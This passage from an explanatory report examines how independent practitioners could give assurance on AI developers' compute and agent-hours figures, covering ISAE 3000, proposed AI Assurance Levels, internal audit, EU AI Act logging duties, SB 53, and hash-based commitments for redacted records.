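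A chip-hour total is much easier, because a company can write down how it counts crashed jobs, requeued jobs and jobs that cross the end of the quarter. Two auditors with the same scheduler records should then get the same number. There is no industry standard, but ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, notes that criteria may be developed for a specific engagement. Agent-hours require more decisions, such as how to count subagents and waiting time, but a company can make those in advance too.

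Evidence is the harder precondition to meet for compute figures. Under ISAE 3000, practitioners who expect a client's restrictions on their work to make any conclusion impossible must decline the engagement, unless the law requires them to accept it. Once work has begun, they may not agree to change the terms without a reasonable justification or ignore evidence gathered before the change. A company that dropped the compute split halfway through an engagement would therefore have to give its auditor a good reason.

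Redaction alone would not disqualify an assessment, since financial auditors don't publish their working papers either and investors rely on a short opinion. But investors can read the accounting rules the company had to follow, and a regulator can inspect the auditor's files. Readers of the METR assessment can't see some of the measures behind its conclusions, and no equivalent regulator inspects METR's files. To give a compute figure the same standing as an audited financial figure, a company could keep its job records secret but would have to publish its counting rules.

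### Four levels of AI assurance

ISAE 3000 distinguishes reasonable from limited assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different scale for audits of AI developers' safety and security claims, from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4. The levels reflect how much an auditor takes on trust from the company. The paper appeared in January, months before the Anthropic assessment began, and three METR employees are among its many authors.

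The table's last column is an interpretation of how the levels apply to compute and usage records, since Brundage and colleagues did not design the scale for published totals.

| Level | What the auditor does | Records this could require |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and speaks mainly about one system | Totals, queries and explanations that the company supplies |
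| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | Scheduler and agent usage records, with evidence that general controls worked all quarter |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted across systems and processes | Second writers' records, checked throughout the year |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Full compute accounting, with evidence that senior managers can't falsify |

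Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, which is consistent with the current lack of workload certificates and sealed server enclosures.

The AAL scale is most useful for stating which kinds of deception the auditor considered, which a reader can't tell from the words "independently verified". An AAL does not replace a conclusion under ISAE 3000. At AAL-2, an auditor might have excellent access and still find the chip-hour total wrong by 5.5 percent, as on the example cluster. A practitioner could also give reasonable assurance on a narrow claim about one cluster without examining the rest of the company.

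Brundage and colleagues list compute allocation among the information that auditors should receive, alongside training processes, governance records and staff interviews. They also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they remain valid and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. A conclusion about agent usage, for example, could lapse when the company moves its researchers to a harness that the auditor hasn't tested. They propose a body modelled on the PCAOB that could revoke weak auditors' accreditation.

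### The company's own auditors

An internal audit team works at the company all year, so it can do checks that an outside assessor who visits for eleven weeks can't, such as watching an access review in July or choosing a training segment to rerun before the company deletes its checkpoints. In 2023, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence need an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Schuett expects such a team to make risk management more effective, give directors a more accurate view of the risks, and serve as a contact point for outside auditors.

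Internal auditors could do the routine checks on compute and usage records that the example company lacked. They could compare the accounting database with the reporting table each month, which would have exposed the 412 missing jobs by mid-September. They could also check emergency changes and keep the evidence for the outside practitioner. ISAE 3000 lets practitioners use internal auditors' work after judging their competence, their objectivity and how systematically they work.

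Internal auditors still depend on the company for their pay and careers. Reporting directly to the board protects them from a research director who wants a better figure, but only if board members want to know the truth. Internal audit therefore reduces the risk of honest mistakes and of fraud below senior management, but outsiders have to check for dishonesty among senior managers themselves.

### What EU law requires companies to log

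Article 12 of the EU's AI Act says that high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help to:

- identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- support the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market
- let the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

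Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Separate articles require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains, witnesses or a second writer.

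These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 12 will rarely cover the records behind a compute or agent-hours figure. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for, so a coding agent that helps researchers train models doesn't qualify merely because it is powerful. The Act also largely excludes research, testing and development on AI systems before they reach the market. An agent that a developer used to evaluate its employees' performance could fall within the high-risk employment category. Its logs would then have to support monitoring of that use, but they would not have to add up to the company's total agent-hours.

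Standards bodies have been working out what such logs should contain. In 2025, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, sent their national members a Draft International Standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC took up the same text as a draft European standard and began another, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. All were still drafts at the end of 2025. Following a European standard gives a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act only after the EU cites that standard in its Official Journal.

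A logging standard that developers adopted voluntarily could still help an auditor of compute records, because common fields make two systems' records easier to match, but it wouldn't show that the records are complete.

### Does any law require assurance of these figures?

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires an independent practitioner to give a conclusion on a developer's total compute, how that compute is split between purposes, or the developer's internal use of agents.

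The EU law comes closest to checking training compute. Providers of general-purpose models must document the computing resources and time used for training, and give that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The Commission can also demand information and evaluate models. A regulator can use these powers to question a reported figure, but the law doesn't require an outside practitioner to test the records behind every figure. These rules also apply to the training of particular models, so they may not cover failed experiments or agents' daily work.

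SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe third parties' role in their assessments. It does not require them to hire an auditor for their compute records. Financial audits may cover what a company spends on chips and cloud services, but not how it divides chip-hours between purposes.

Voluntary commitments go further than these laws. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Each company and its chosen evaluator can still decide whether the review covers compute records.

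### Keeping records secret and checkable

Anthropic considers compute and training information too commercially sensitive to publish, and gives evaluators deep access instead. Inspectors working on site can read job records without taking copies away. EconoTimes reports that METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

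Assessors also need confidentiality rules for their own staff. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. ISAE 3000 also requires an assurance practitioner to keep working papers detailed enough for an experienced practitioner from outside the engagement to understand the work. If the papers can't leave the building, the company and the practitioner could store them on site, encrypted with a key that only the practitioner holds, and keep a backup that the company can't delete alone.

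Companies can also disclose less to some readers than to others. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. A practitioner could publicly confirm that at least 40 percent of chip-hours went to research without revealing the total. For individual jobs, a log that hashes each field separately lets the company reveal the chip count and times while hiding the project's name.

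If a company redacts its compute split from a 2026 assessment and releases it in 2028, after the figures have lost their commercial value, readers cannot tell whether these are the records the assessor saw. Tamper-evident logs could reduce this problem if the assessor lodged a checkpoint of the log at the time of the assessment. This use is an inference from how checkpoints work, not an established practice among AI evaluators.

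If the assessor had relied on 40 files, the procedure might run like this:

1. The assessor adds a long random number to each file, hashes the result, and combines the 40 hashes in a Merkle tree.
2. The public report includes the tree head and the number of files, and the assessor and the company each keep the random numbers.
3. When the company later releases a file, it also releases that file's random number and up to six other hashes from the tree.
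4. A reader recomputes the tree head and compares it with the one printed in the 2026 report.

The random numbers matter because redacted figures and employees' names are often easy to guess. A percentage with one decimal place, for example, has only 1,001 possible values. The assessor also has to calculate the hashes from the copies it used, because a company that supplied the hashes could calculate them from cleaned-up files instead.

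A match would prove that the released file is the one assessed, but the file could already have been false in 2026. The company could also release three favorable files and withhold the other 37, though readers would know that 37 were missing. Regulators could use the same tree head sooner, to confirm that the unredacted records a company sends them are the ones its assessor saw.
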